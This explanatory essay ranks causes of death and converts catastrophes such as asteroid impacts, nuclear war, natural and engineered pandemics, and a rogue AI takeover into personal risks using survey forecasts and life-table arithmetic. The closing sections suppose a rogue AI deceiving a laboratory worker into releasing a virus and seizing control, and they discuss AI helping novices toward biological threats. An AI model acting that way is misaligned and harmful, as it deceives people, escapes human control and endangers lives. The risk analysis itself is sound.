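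An ageing population can change which causes of death are most common, even if the risks at each age stay the same. Suppose a country has 100 million people, of whom 1 million are over 80. If dementia kills 2% of people over 80 each year and hardly anyone younger, while road crashes kill 20 in every 100,000 people of all ages, each cause kills 20,000 people a year. If the number of people over 80 triples while the total population stays the same, dementia will kill 60,000 a year and road crashes will still kill 20,000.

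Tejada-Vera and colleagues describe the same effect in age-adjusted rankings, where giving more weight to older people moves the diseases of old age up the list, so they say nobody should use age-adjusted rates to rank causes of death. As the world ages, older people actually become a larger share of the population, which should move heart disease, stroke, cancer and dementia up the ranking relative to the infections and birth complications that kill small children.

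How much the leading causes of death change by 2050 also depends on death rates at each age, which are harder to predict than the number of old people. Everyone who will be 80 in 2050 is already over 50, so demographers can estimate their numbers fairly well. But smoking, obesity, drug use and medical treatment could all change a great deal by then. *Global Health 2050*, a *Lancet* commission report, concluded that well-targeted health spending could cut the probability of dying before 70 by as much as half by mid-century. The people saved would die later, mostly at ages when heart disease, cancer and dementia are common.

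### Why curing one disease adds fewer years than its toll suggests

Heart disease causes more than a fifth of American deaths, but curing it completely would add only about 3 years to a life expectancy of 79, an increase of less than 4%.

A life table can show how eliminating heart disease would change life expectancy. If heart disease causes 22.2% of deaths at every age, eliminating it would leave 77.8% of the original death rate, assuming death rates from other causes stay the same. The new chance of surviving to any age would be the old chance raised to the power 0.778. The share of newborns who reach 85 would rise only from 43.8% to 52.6%, because many of those saved from heart disease would die of cancer, strokes, infections or dementia before 85. Repeating this calculation for every age and adding the extra years lived to current life expectancy gives a new life expectancy of about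 82.

As with years of life lost, a prevented death counts for more the younger the person is. In this calculation, preventing a heart disease death adds about 13 years on average, and preventing a road death adds about 41 if crashes kill people of all ages at the same rate. Ending all road deaths would raise life expectancy by about 0.4 years, even though they account for only about 1.4% of all deaths.

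American life expectancy rose by 0.6 years between 2023 and 2024. Fewer deaths from accidents accounted for 45.3% of the improvement, compared with 9.0% for heart disease and 6.5% for cancer (Arias et al.). Accidents caused only about 6% of deaths in 2024. They contributed so much to the improvement partly because accidental deaths fell sharply, and partly because many of the people who would otherwise have died were young, so preventing their deaths added more years of life.

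The estimate of 3 years assumes that a person saved from heart disease has the same risk from other causes as anyone else of that age. This is doubtful, since people with heart disease often also have diabetes or damaged kidneys. If they died of those soon afterwards, the cure would add less than 3 years. A cure that reversed damage to the arteries could add more, because it would also prevent many strokes. The same uncertainty applies to any cure for a single disease.

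## Turning a rare catastrophe into a personal risk: asteroids and nuclear war

To put asteroid impacts and nuclear war on the same list as heart disease, somebody has to estimate how often they happen and how many people die when they do. For one kind of event, a person's annual risk is the probability that it happens in a given year multiplied by the *share killed*, the fraction of people who die if it does. Catastrophes come in different sizes, so the full formula adds them up:

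annual risk = (*p*₁ × *s*₁) + (*p*₂ × *s*₂) + … + (*p*ₙ × *s*ₙ)

Here *p*₁ is the yearly probability of an event in the first size range, *s*₁ is the share of people it kills, and so on. The size ranges must not overlap, or the same event counts twice.

If a war that would kill half of humanity has a 0.2% chance of happening each year, each person's annual risk of dying in it is 0.1%. That is higher than a 20-year-old American's annual risk of dying from all ordinary causes (0.07%). The average toll would be about 8 million deaths a year, but almost every year would have none and a very rare one would have 4 billion. There would be a 94% chance of going 30 years without the war, so a long run of years without deaths is weak evidence that a danger like this is small.

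### The asteroid calculation

The planetary scientists Clark Chapman and David Morrison published the best-known calculation of this kind in *Nature* in 1994. *The Impact Hazard* (Morrison, Chapman and Slovic, 1993), a companion chapter, sets out the steps.

The estimated frequency of impacts came mainly from craters on the Moon's dark plains, which preserve a record of about 3 billion years. Counts of asteroids that cross the Earth's orbit gave a similar frequency.

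The estimate of deaths from smaller impacts starts from the explosion over Tunguska in Siberia in 1908, which flattened about 100,000 hectares of forest. Multiplying an explosion's energy by 1,000 multiplies the area it destroys by only about 100. At the world's average population density, a Tunguska-sized explosion would kill about 14,000 people. Most such explosions would kill nobody because they would happen over the sea or empty land, but a few would destroy cities.

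The main danger from larger asteroids is famine. The blast from one about 2 km across would kill about 20 million people and throw fine dust into the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather. The dust would block sunlight, and a few degrees of cooling over several months could ruin harvests around the world. Few countries store a year's worth of food. Morrison and colleagues assumed that 1.5 billion people would die, out of about 5 billion then alive, and that such impacts happen about twice in a million years. That averages 3,000 deaths a year.

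| Asteroid diameter | Average deaths a year | Annual risk per person |
|---|---|---|
| 50–300 m | 20 | 1 in 250 million |
| 300 m–2 km, on land | 30 | 1 in 170 million |
| 300 m–2 km, in the ocean | 300 (very uncertain) | 1 in 17 million |
| 2–4 km | 3,000 | 1 in 1.7 million |
| Over 4 km | Under 300 | Under 1 in 17 million |

Adding the rows gives about 3,650 deaths a year, or an annual risk of 1 in 1.4 million. Over 70 years, that comes to about 1 in 20,000, the lifetime risk that Morrison and colleagues reported. Ball told newspaper readers in *Beware bolts from the blue* that this made death by impact about as likely as death in an aeroplane crash. The impact risk was equivalent to about 180 American deaths a year, more than the average of 142 a year that floods caused between 1966 and 1989.

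Morrison and colleagues assumed the figure of 1.5 billion deaths rather than calculating it. They defined a global catastrophe as an impact that kills more than a quarter of humanity, then estimated that an asteroid would have to be somewhere between just under 1 km and just under 4 km across to cause one. Smaller asteroids hit much more often, so the lifetime risk could be as high as 1 in 5,000 or as low as 1 in 100,000, depending on that size.

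### How sky surveys lowered the risk

By 1993, astronomers had catalogued fewer than 10% of the asteroids about 1 km across that cross the Earth's orbit, and any of the others might have been on course to hit the Earth. By 2004, they had found well over half of an estimated 1,100 asteroids larger than 1 km (Chapman, 2004, *The hazard of near-Earth asteroid impacts on earth*). No asteroid discovered so far has a meaningful chance of hitting the Earth, according to *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (Nugent, Andersen and colleagues, 2025).

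The remaining risk comes from undiscovered asteroids and from comets. Morrison and colleagues attributed about a quarter of the total risk to comets that would arrive with little warning. If the original lifetime risk was 1 in 20,000, finding half the dangerous asteroids and ruling out an impact from them lowers it to about 1 in 32,000, and doing the same for 90% lowers it to about 1 in 62,000. Even a complete asteroid survey would leave a 1 in 80,000 risk from comets. The actual risk probably fell faster at first, because the largest asteroids are the easiest to find.

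Much of the risk that scientists calculated in 1993 reflected their ignorance of which asteroids, if any, would hit the Earth this century. The surveys reduced that ignorance without changing any asteroid's path. Finding one on a collision course would have raised the estimated risk sharply, though people might then have been able to do something about it. NASA's DART mission showed in 2022 that a spacecraft could alter the path of an asteroid about 150 m across, changing its speed by 2.6 millimetres per second. Over years or decades, a change that small could make an asteroid miss the Earth.

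Estimates of how often asteroids hit the Earth have changed much less than the risk from undiscovered asteroids. In 1958, the yearly chance of an impact by an asteroid over 130 m was estimated at 4.6 in 100,000. For asteroids over 140 m, Nugent and colleagues got 9 in 100,000 by simulating the paths of 5 million asteroids over 150 years. Only three of the simulated asteroids hit the Earth, so one more or fewer would have changed the result by a third.

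At that rate, there is about a 0.65% chance of such an impact during a 71-year life. Nugent and colleagues point out that this is higher than a person's chance of being struck by lightning. But it is the chance of an impact anywhere on Earth, and many impacts of that size would kill nobody. Even if each one killed a million people, a given person's lifetime risk of dying in one would be only about 1 in 1.3 million.

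A person's risk from asteroids depends somewhat on where they live. *Global Asteroid Risk Analysis* (2014) estimates expected deaths by multiplying the chance of an impact in each square of a world map by the number of people there. A crowded city therefore scores higher than farmland, although a city resident is no more likely to be hit than a farmer. Living near the sea matters more than living in a city. Morrison and colleagues thought that at most 10% of people lived where a tsunami could reach them. If all of the average 300 deaths a year from ocean impacts were among those people, their annual risk from tsunamis would be about 1 in 1.7 million, which would nearly double their total risk.

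### How likely nuclear war is

Nuclear war has no long record comparable to the craters left by asteroids. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but those 81 years are consistent with a wide range of probabilities. If the chance of a nuclear war were 0.1% a year, the chance of getting through 81 years without one would be 92%. At 1% a year it would be 44%, and at 3% about 8%. The record is therefore some evidence against a probability as high as 3% a year, but it is much less useful for distinguishing 0.1% from 1%.

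Near misses provide more data. In 1983, for example, a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. Researchers can estimate how often such incidents happen and multiply by the chance that one leads to war. If there were a dangerous false alarm every ten years, and each had a 1 in 50 chance of starting a war, the annual probability would be 0.2%. But researchers would have to rely mostly on judgement for the 1 in 50, because no false alarm has yet started a nuclear war. Two models put the probability of full-scale nuclear war at about 1% a year, according to *Preliminary Automated Determination of Edibility of Alternative Foods*, a paper on emergency food.

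Researchers can also estimate the risk of nuclear war by asking experts. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, Forecasting Research Institute, 2024) reports a survey of 110 nuclear experts and 41 *superforecasters*, people with a proven record of accurate short-term forecasts. They estimated the probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045. The median estimate was 5% among experts and 1% among superforecasters, or about 0.24% and 0.05% a year if the risk is spread evenly over 21 years.

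Estimates varied widely within both groups. The middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 1% to 18.5%, and the middle half of the superforecasters' from 0.15% to 2.3%. People who gave high probabilities cited tensions between nuclear powers, the spread of nuclear weapons and the decline of arms control. Those who gave low probabilities argued that deterrence has worked since 1945, and that killing 10 million people would probably take a large exchange aimed at cities.

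The forecasts also depend on events that could happen soon. The median expert gave a 25% chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030, and thought that an invasion would roughly double the risk of a nuclear catastrophe and that a war between Russia and the United States would triple it. The participants answered in spring 2024, so their forecasts don't reflect anything that has happened since.

Earlier surveys produced very different numbers, partly because they asked about different events. In 2005, 79 security experts gave a median 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years, or about 2.2% a year, but that attack could have been a single bomb. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters put the chance of nuclear weapons killing at least 10% of humanity by 2050 at about 0.06% a year. This is slightly higher than the 0.05% from the 2024 survey, even though that survey asked about a war killing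 10 million people, which must be at least as likely. The two groups were different and answered two years apart, but the mismatch suggests that estimates of such small probabilities are rough.

The chance of a large nuclear war can be easier to estimate in two steps. In a pilot study, Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) asked forecasters and experts about the first use of a nuclear weapon and about escalation afterwards. Two people can both put the chance of a large nuclear war at 1% for different reasons. One might see a 10% chance that somebody uses a weapon and a 10% chance that it escalates, while the other sees a 2% chance of use and a 50% chance of escalation. If a country did use one nuclear weapon, the first would put the chance of a large war at 10% and the second at 50%.

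### Deaths from blast and famine

Ten million deaths is about 0.12% of the world's population, so a survey that uses this threshold gives a probability but little information about the share of people killed. A nuclear war could kill far more than ten million people, mostly through famine.

Burning cities would produce soot. If the soot reached the stratosphere, where rain couldn't wash it out, it could stay there for more than a decade, absorbing sunlight and cooling the surface. This *nuclear winter* would destroy harvests in much the same way as dust from a large asteroid. The main estimate of the famine comes from a 2022 paper in *Nature Food* by Lili Xia and colleagues, who combined models of the climate, crops and food supply. According to *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (Xu, Xia and colleagues, 2026), the 2022 paper found that between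 260 million and 5.3 billion people would go short of food, depending on the size of the war. The 2026 paper puts direct deaths at tens to hundreds of millions. The 2025 review *Extinction of the human species* gives the 2022 paper's estimates as more than 2 billion deaths from a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion from one between the United States and Russia.

Other effects seem small by comparison. Xu and colleagues studied the extra ultraviolet radiation that would get through a damaged ozone layer. In their simulations, a war between India and Pakistan that put 5 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere would cause up to 75,000 additional skin cancer deaths over the following century. A US–Russian war that produced 150 million tonnes of soot would reduce skin cancer deaths, because the soot would block so much sunlight.

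The famine estimates depend on a long chain of assumptions, and the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) describes large uncertainties at almost every step. Nobody knows how many weapons the countries would use, though a committee of scientists thought they were more likely to use about half of an arsenal than all of it. Modern cities may burn differently from the cities that burned in the Second World War. Rain might wash out much of the soot before it reached the stratosphere. If four steps could each be wrong by a factor of two, the errors could combine to make the final estimate 16 times too high or too low. The committee did no modelling of its own and did not offer a better estimate of the death toll.

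Scientists disagree most about how much soot a nuclear war would put into the upper atmosphere. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, says researchers largely agree that a lot of soot there would cause severe cooling. Scientists at universities and civilian agencies generally expect a large war to put that much there, while scientists at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons are more sceptical. Ross suspects that the laboratories' interest in nuclear weapons has influenced their scientists. Even if so, that wouldn't settle how high the smoke would rise. A United Nations panel is due to report on the effects of nuclear war in 2027.

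Even if the climate models are right, the death toll depends on how people respond. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* designs balanced diets from foods that people might still be able to produce after a war that put 150 million tonnes of soot into the atmosphere. These foods could save many people if factories, power supplies and trade kept working, but a large war might destroy much of that.

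### A personal risk from nuclear war

The remaining step in turning these estimates into a personal risk is to average the share of humanity killed over wars of different sizes. Suppose that, among wars that kill more than 10 million people, six in ten kill 0.5% of humanity, three in ten kill 10% and one in ten kills 60%. The average share killed is then 9.3%, and almost two-thirds of that comes from the rarest and worst wars. A small change in the probability of these wars would therefore change the average a lot.

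The table below uses average shares of 1%, 10% and 30%. The lowest fits a mild nuclear winter, with most deaths caused by the explosions. The highest requires Xia and colleagues' estimates to be roughly right. The table assumes the annual probability stays the same for 30 years, which extends the forecasts about ten years beyond 2045.

| Source of the probability | Chance of war in 30 years | Personal risk if 1% die | If 10% die | If 30% die |
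|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1.4% | 0.014% | 0.14% | 0.4% |
| Experts | 7% | 0.07% | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| Models with 1% a year | 26% | 0.26% | 2.6% | 7.8% |

The highest figure is more than 500 times the lowest. For comparison, over 30 years a 20-year-old American has at least a 1.3% risk of dying in an accident, and about a 0.4% risk each of dying from a road crash, suicide or an accidental opioid overdose. If a nuclear war killed 10% of people, the experts' median estimate would put it below accidents as a whole but above each of the other three causes. The superforecasters' median would put it below all four.

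Asteroids rank far below the leading causes of death under all of these assumptions. If surveys have ruled out 90% of the dangerous asteroids, the 30-year risk is about 0.0007%, a twentieth of the lowest figure for nuclear war. Reducing Morrison and colleagues' full range by the same 90% gives a lifetime risk between about 1 in 15,000 and 1 in 300,000.

These are world averages, and nuclear war is much more dangerous in some places than others. The experts in Williams and colleagues' survey thought a war between Russia and NATO the most likely cause of a catastrophe, but they spread the risk fairly evenly among five rivalries, including those between India and Pakistan and on the Korean Peninsula. Suppose a war between Russia and NATO accounts for a quarter of the experts' 7%. If that war would kill half the people in a large American city, someone living there has about a 0.9% chance of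 dying in it over 30 years. If it would kill 5% of New Zealanders, each has about a 0.09% chance.

However, people far from the explosions could still starve in a global famine, for example if their country imports most of its grain. New Zealand exports a lot of dairy products and meat, but it would lose its imports if trade stopped. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* studies which crops could then feed the country during nuclear winters of different severity.

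### Why extinction risks rank differently

*Extinction of the human species* concludes that nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly. Even 5 billion deaths would leave more than 3 billion people alive. Nuclear war could therefore rank high among the things likely to kill a particular person even if it ranks low among extinction risks.

An asteroid or comet impact like the one that probably killed the dinosaurs happens about once in 100 million years. If it killed all 5 billion people alive in 1993, that would average 50 deaths a year. Impacts that kill 1.5 billion people happen about 200 times as often, so they average 3,000 deaths a year. The largest asteroids and comets therefore matter most for human extinction, but before the surveys began, the smaller ones were 60 times as likely to kill any given person.

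The same arithmetic can be used to compare dangers. If the probability of nuclear war matches the experts' median and such a war would kill 10% of people, each person has a 0.7% risk of dying in one over 30 years. Someone might think that rogue AI has a 0.3% chance of causing human extinction over the same period and would otherwise kill nobody. That person could consistently consider rogue AI a greater threat to humanity than nuclear war, but still expect to be more likely to die in a nuclear war.

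## Natural and engineered pandemics

A pandemic has topped the official rankings of causes of death, which asteroids and nuclear weapons have never come close to doing. WHO estimates that COVID-19 directly killed 5.3 million people in 2020, when it was the world's third leading cause of death, and 9.4 million in 2021, when it was the first. In 2023 it killed 900,000 and ranked fourteenth. Because the toll varies so much from year to year, a fair estimate of the risk needs an average over a much longer period.

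### Direct and excess deaths

Those figures count *direct* deaths, which are deaths from infection with the virus. *Excess deaths* are deaths from any cause above the number expected from earlier trends. If statisticians expect 100,000 deaths in a country in a year and 115,000 people die, the country has 15,000 excess deaths. Some of those people may have died of COVID-19 without taking a test. Others may have died of a heart attack when the local hospital was full.

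Excess deaths are a net figure, so any deaths that the pandemic prevented reduce the total. People who stayed at home had fewer car crashes and caught influenza less often. Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues report in *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential* that Australia, Japan and New Zealand had fewer deaths than expected in 2020 and 2021.

WHO's *World Health Statistics 2026* (2026) estimates that 22.1 million excess deaths occurred worldwide from 2020 to 2023, or about one for every 360 people alive. Countries reported only 7.0 million COVID-19 deaths in that period. In 2021, the worst year, 10.4 million excess deaths brought total deaths to 17.9% above the expected number. WHO thinks that disrupted health care explains much of the early gap between reported and excess deaths, and that countries later missed many COVID-19 deaths because they tested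 less.

This explanation is hard to reconcile with WHO's own ranking for 2023. There were 3.3 million excess deaths that year, but WHO attributes only 0.9 million deaths directly to COVID-19. If all the excess deaths were from COVID-19, the disease would have ranked fourth instead of fourteenth. However, adding 3.3 million deaths to the list would count many people twice, because they are already on it under heart disease, pneumonia or another cause. *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories* tries to correct for this by identifying causes of death that rose suddenly between 2020 and 2023 and reassigning to COVID-19 the deaths it considers misclassified.

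The pandemic also gave an example of competing risks. Deaths from lower respiratory infections rose back to their 2019 level of 2.7 million after 2022, and WHO attributes the rise partly to COVID-19 killing fewer people.

The 22.1 million excess deaths average about 0.9 million a year over 2000 to 2023, slightly more than the number of people who died from falls in 2023. Over the four pandemic years alone, they average 5.5 million a year, which would rank third among causes of death. The average for a period ending in 2019 would be far lower than either.

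### Four centuries of epidemics

A longer record makes the choice of period matter less. *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) compiles a record of 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945. It excludes later epidemics because vaccines and effective treatments ended some of them early.

"Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics" calculates the *intensity* of each epidemic with good enough records, defined as the number of deaths per year divided by the world's population. It estimates that the 1918 influenza pandemic killed about 32 million people, with an intensity of 5.7 deaths per 1,000 people a year. The probability of an epidemic falls slowly as intensity rises, so an epidemic ten times as intense as another is about a fifth as likely.

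The number of new epidemics varied much more over time, by a factor of nine. If epidemics start as often as they did from 2000 to 2019, Marani and colleagues expect one at least as intense as the 1918 pandemic about once in 400 years. At the higher rate around 1918, they would expect one every 91 years. They warn that environmental change could triple the present rate by bringing people into contact with more animal diseases.

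Their best-known result, a 38% chance of experiencing a pandemic like COVID-19 in a 100-year lifetime, is for a pandemic eight times as intense as the one that happened. That is their rough guess at how intense COVID-19 would have been if nobody had tried to slow it. They expect a pandemic of the intensity they observed about once in 59 years, which gives an 82% chance over a century. They calculated that intensity from reported deaths. With WHO's estimates of direct deaths in 2020 and 2021, it would be nearly three times as high, and their curve would give a pandemic that intense roughly once in 110 years.

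The curve can also provide an average number of deaths. For severe epidemics, the yearly probability of one with an intensity of at least *i* is approximately

0.0025 × (5.7 ÷ *i*)^0.71

where *i* is in deaths per 1,000 people a year. An epidemic that kills ten times as many people at a fifth of the probability adds twice as much to the average. The next tenfold increase doubles the contribution again, so the average depends heavily on the worst epidemic that the calculation allows.

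Suppose epidemics last two years and the population stays at 8.3 billion. If no epidemic can be more intense than the 1918 pandemic, epidemics would kill an average of about 0.8 million people a year. The average rises to about 1.9 million if the worst epidemic can kill 20% of humanity, and to about 3 million if it can kill everyone. These figures may be too high because the curve is based on a time when doctors had few vaccines and no intensive care.

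### Simulating next year 100,000 times

Madhav and colleagues estimated the risk with simulations, much as insurers do for earthquakes and hurricanes. Their model starts outbreaks that differ in traits such as how easily the disease spreads and how often it kills. It follows each outbreak around the world, accounting for travel, medical care and governments' attempts to stop it. They simulated the coming year 100,000 times and averaged the results.

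Pandemics of influenza and new coronaviruses killed an average of 2.5 million people a year in these simulations. Ebola and similar diseases added only about 26,000 deaths a year because, although they kill a larger share of the people they infect, they spread less easily.

| Deaths in a respiratory pandemic | Chance that one starts in a given year | Chance over 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 million | 6.3% | 80% |
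| At least 10 million | 4.2% | 66% |
| At least 25 million | 2.6% | 48% |
| At least 100 million | 0.6% | 14% |

Very few years would have a death toll near the average. Outbreaks that kill more than about 1,400 people start in only one year out of ten. Pandemics that kill more than 50 million people make up 1.4% of the simulated outbreaks but cause 68% of the deaths.

Madhav and colleagues put the yearly chance of a pandemic at least as deadly as COVID-19 at 2–3%. For COVID-19's toll, they use the 6.5 million deaths that countries had reported by the end of 2022, but in their simulations a pandemic that kills at least 8 million people has a 4.5% chance. The 2–3% range corresponds to a toll of about 22 to 35 million, which is closer to WHO's estimate of excess deaths.

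An average of 2.5 million deaths a year would put pandemics fifth in WHO's ranking for 2023, between lower respiratory infections and dementia. This average is also within the range from Marani and colleagues' curve. The simulations leave out diseases unknown to science and deaths that occur after a new disease becomes permanent, as COVID-19 has. Madhav and colleagues therefore consider their estimate a lower bound, although they say the largest pandemics are very uncertain because extreme measures might stop one early or societal collapse might make it much worse.

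Worldwide, people aged 20 to 39 have an average 3 in 10,000 chance of dying in a natural pandemic each year. Across all ages, Americans have about two-thirds of the world's average risk. If that ratio holds for young adults, a 20-year-old American has about a 0.6% chance of dying in a natural pandemic over the next 30 years. That is higher than their risk from road crashes, suicide or accidental opioid overdoses, but less than half their risk from all accidents. It is also close to their risk from nuclear war, if the experts' median estimate is right and such a war would kill 10% of people.

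By the same reasoning, a 70-year-old American has about a 0.4% chance of dying in a pandemic within ten years. Old people are more likely than young adults to die in a pandemic, but pandemics rank lower among their likely causes of death, far below heart disease at about 5%.

### Forecasts of human-caused epidemics

Neither of these methods works for engineered pandemics, because biological attacks have been very rare. Researchers have instead asked people to judge how likely such a pandemic is.

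The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading general forecasters. The median expert gave a 0.3% probability that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people.

When the experts imagined that AI could match the best of several teams of virologists on a written test about troubleshooting laboratory experiments, their median estimate rose to 1.5%. When they imagined that AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus, the median was 1.25%. The median fell back to 0.4% when they also assumed that AI companies prevented users from bypassing their models' safeguards and that the law required companies selling synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

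Most participants thought that AI would not match the virologists on the written test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. The risk is not necessarily 1.5% now, because the experts may have misjudged how relevant the test is to real attacks. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a 2024 review, calls the existing research on AI and biological risk immature and often speculative.

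Experts and forecasters also disagree about the risk without AI. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters generally gave lower probabilities of biological catastrophe than biological risk experts did, except for natural diseases (Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*).

### A trial of AI help in the laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps beginners do practical work. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks, which together resembled the process of making a virus. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and leading AI models, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. The models did not have the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

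Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. With only nine successes in total, chance could easily have hidden a real effect. The 95% confidence interval for the AI group's chance of success runs from about a quarter to 2.6 times that of the internet group.

Other results suggest that AI helped a little. Combining all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the range of 0.74 to 2.62 includes no benefit. A larger share of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. But the models often gave wrong information on one of the harder tasks, and both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource.

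The trial is good evidence that AI models from mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent virologists within eight weeks. It is weaker evidence about people with laboratory training or more time, and it did not test later models. OpenAI had already warned that models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, as quoted in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025).

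*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports that the results surprised most of the 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists who had tried to predict them. Their median prediction was that 27% of the AI group would succeed. The virologists expected 40%, while the superforecasters came closest with 16%.

After the forecasters saw the results, their median probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This change was small given how much the results surprised them, and 30 of the 65 who answered again did not change their forecast. The median would be 0.7% if a later trial found that 25% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 5% of the internet group. They expected progress to be slow, with 7% of AI users succeeding in a repeat of the trial in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

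### How many people would die

These surveys cover outbreaks that kill at least 100,000 people, or about one person in 83,000 worldwide. Parry and colleagues also included outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage. As with nuclear war, each person's risk also depends on how many people die. The table uses 0.2%, the median after the trial, and 1.5%, the experts' median if AI has the skills they were asked to imagine.

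| Deaths if an outbreak happens | Average deaths a year at 0.2% | Average deaths a year at 1.5% | Personal risk over 30 years at 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 200 | 1,500 | 0.0005% |
| 2.5 million | 5,000 | 37,500 | 0.014% |
| 22 million, as in COVID-19 | 44,000 | 330,000 | 0.12% |
| 830 million, a tenth of humanity | 1.7 million | 12 million | 4.4% |

The expected death toll depends far more on how many people each outbreak kills than on the choice between the two probabilities. If every outbreak killed a tenth of humanity, a 1.5% yearly chance would mean that human-caused epidemics kill more people per year on average than heart disease. But the forecasters were not asked about an event that large, and most outbreaks that pass the 100,000 threshold would probably be much smaller.

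Righetti estimates how likely attacks by individuals or very small groups are and how many people they would kill. He multiplies the number of people able to make a dangerous virus by the fraction who would try in a given year, then by the chance that an attack starts an epidemic. He assumes such an epidemic would kill about 2.5 million people, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million.

He estimates a 0.15% chance of an epidemic a year and 2,000 expected deaths. If AI could teach laboratory skills and help plan attacks, and nobody took further precautions, he estimates these would rise to 1.0% a year and 14,000 deaths. The number of people capable of an attack would rise elevenfold, but the risk would rise less because he assumes that those with less training are less likely to try. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed his work gave a median estimate of 8,000 deaths for the same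 scenario.

Even 14,000 deaths a year is less than a hundredth of Madhav and colleagues' estimate for natural pandemics. Righetti's 90% range runs from 1,200 to 305,000 deaths a year, and the estimate for natural pandemics is about eight times the top of that range. But his estimate excludes pandemics caused by governments, larger groups and laboratory accidents. Someone who thinks an engineered pandemic could kill a large share of humanity could reasonably rank engineered pandemics above natural ones.

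### Counting an AI-assisted attack once

If a man used an AI model to help him make a virus that killed a million people, doctors would record the deaths as infections, a court might convict him of murder, and many people would blame AI. All of them could be right, but a list that put the deaths under infections, murder and AI would count each death three times.

Classifying each death by who or what started the outbreak avoids double counting. If a disease spreads naturally from animals to people, the deaths count under natural pandemics. If a person releases a pathogen, deliberately or by accident, the deaths count under human-caused pandemics, whether or not AI helped. If a rogue AI system starts the outbreak in pursuit of its own goals, the deaths count under rogue AI. This classification goes one step further back than the underlying cause on a death certificate, which would be the disease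 itself.

By this rule, if a rogue AI system tricks a laboratory worker into releasing a virus, the deaths count under rogue AI because the worker was carrying out the system's plan. If a terrorist tells an AI agent to kill as many people as possible and then can't stop it, the deaths count under human-caused pandemics because the terrorist chose the goal. Some people would also call that an AI catastrophe, so comparing forecasts requires checking which deaths each one includes.

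Some of the estimates in this section also overlap, so they can't all be added together. Madhav and colleagues leave out attacks and laboratory accidents, so their figure for natural pandemics can be added to one for human-caused epidemics. Righetti's figure can't be added to the Forecasting Research Institute's, because the institute's total already includes attacks by individuals. Adding a separate line for AI-assisted terrorism to the 1.5% forecast would also count the same risk twice, because the forecast already includes AI's help.

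Researchers can count the deaths AI contributes to separately, as they do for smoking. A smoker who dies of lung cancer counts once in the ranking, under lung cancer, and also appears in a separate table of deaths due to smoking. In the institute's survey, the median risk rises from 0.3% without the new AI skills to 1.5% with them, so AI would account for roughly four-fifths of the higher figure. Those deaths could go in a table of AI's contributions, but the ranking would still list them under human-caused pandemics.

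## How likely rogue AI is to kill a person alive today

A personal risk from nuclear war needs two numbers: the probability of a war and the share of people it would kill. Rogue AI needs a third, because nuclear weapons already exist and AI capable of taking over apparently does not. The risk of dying in an AI takeover within a given period is

personal risk = *a* × *t* × *s*

Here *a* is the probability that AI capable of a takeover arrives during the period, *t* is the probability that it takes over if it arrives, and *s* is the share of people who die if it takes over. Deaths in failed takeover attempts would add to this risk.

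### A worked example

Suppose, purely for illustration, that such AI has a 60% chance of arriving in the next 30 years and a 10% chance of then taking over, and that a takeover would kill half of humanity. A person's risk of being killed would then be 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 3%.

Comparing this risk with other causes of death at different ages requires spreading it over years. If the AI is equally likely to arrive in each of the 30 years, the chance for any one year is 2%, and the risk of dying from it that year is 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.1%. Unlike the annual risks in a life table, these can be added, because each uses the chance, as seen from today, that the AI arrives in that particular year, and it can arrive only once. The total needs correcting only for people who die of something else first.

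The table includes that correction, based on 2024 American death rates and the assumption that the takeover and the deaths happen in the year the AI arrives. The third column keeps the 60% but places all of it in the first ten years.

| Age now | 30-year AI risk, arrival spread over 30 years | 30-year AI risk, arrival within 10 years | Leading ordinary cause over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.9% | 3.0% | Accidents, 1.3% or more |
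| 40 | 2.8% | 3.0% | Cancer and heart disease, about 4% each |
| 70 | 1.6% | 2.7% | Heart disease, 22% |

With these invented numbers, rogue AI would be the most likely cause of death for the 20-year-old and a minor risk for the 70-year-old. An early arrival would change the 70-year-old's risk the most, because they would otherwise probably die of something else before the AI existed.

### When AI capable of a takeover might arrive

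Experts usually forecast when AI will reach human level, not when it will be capable of a takeover, and the two could be years apart. A system that was very good at hacking, planning and persuasion might be able to take over before it could do every human job. But a system that beat people at all office work might still need them to run power stations and chip factories.

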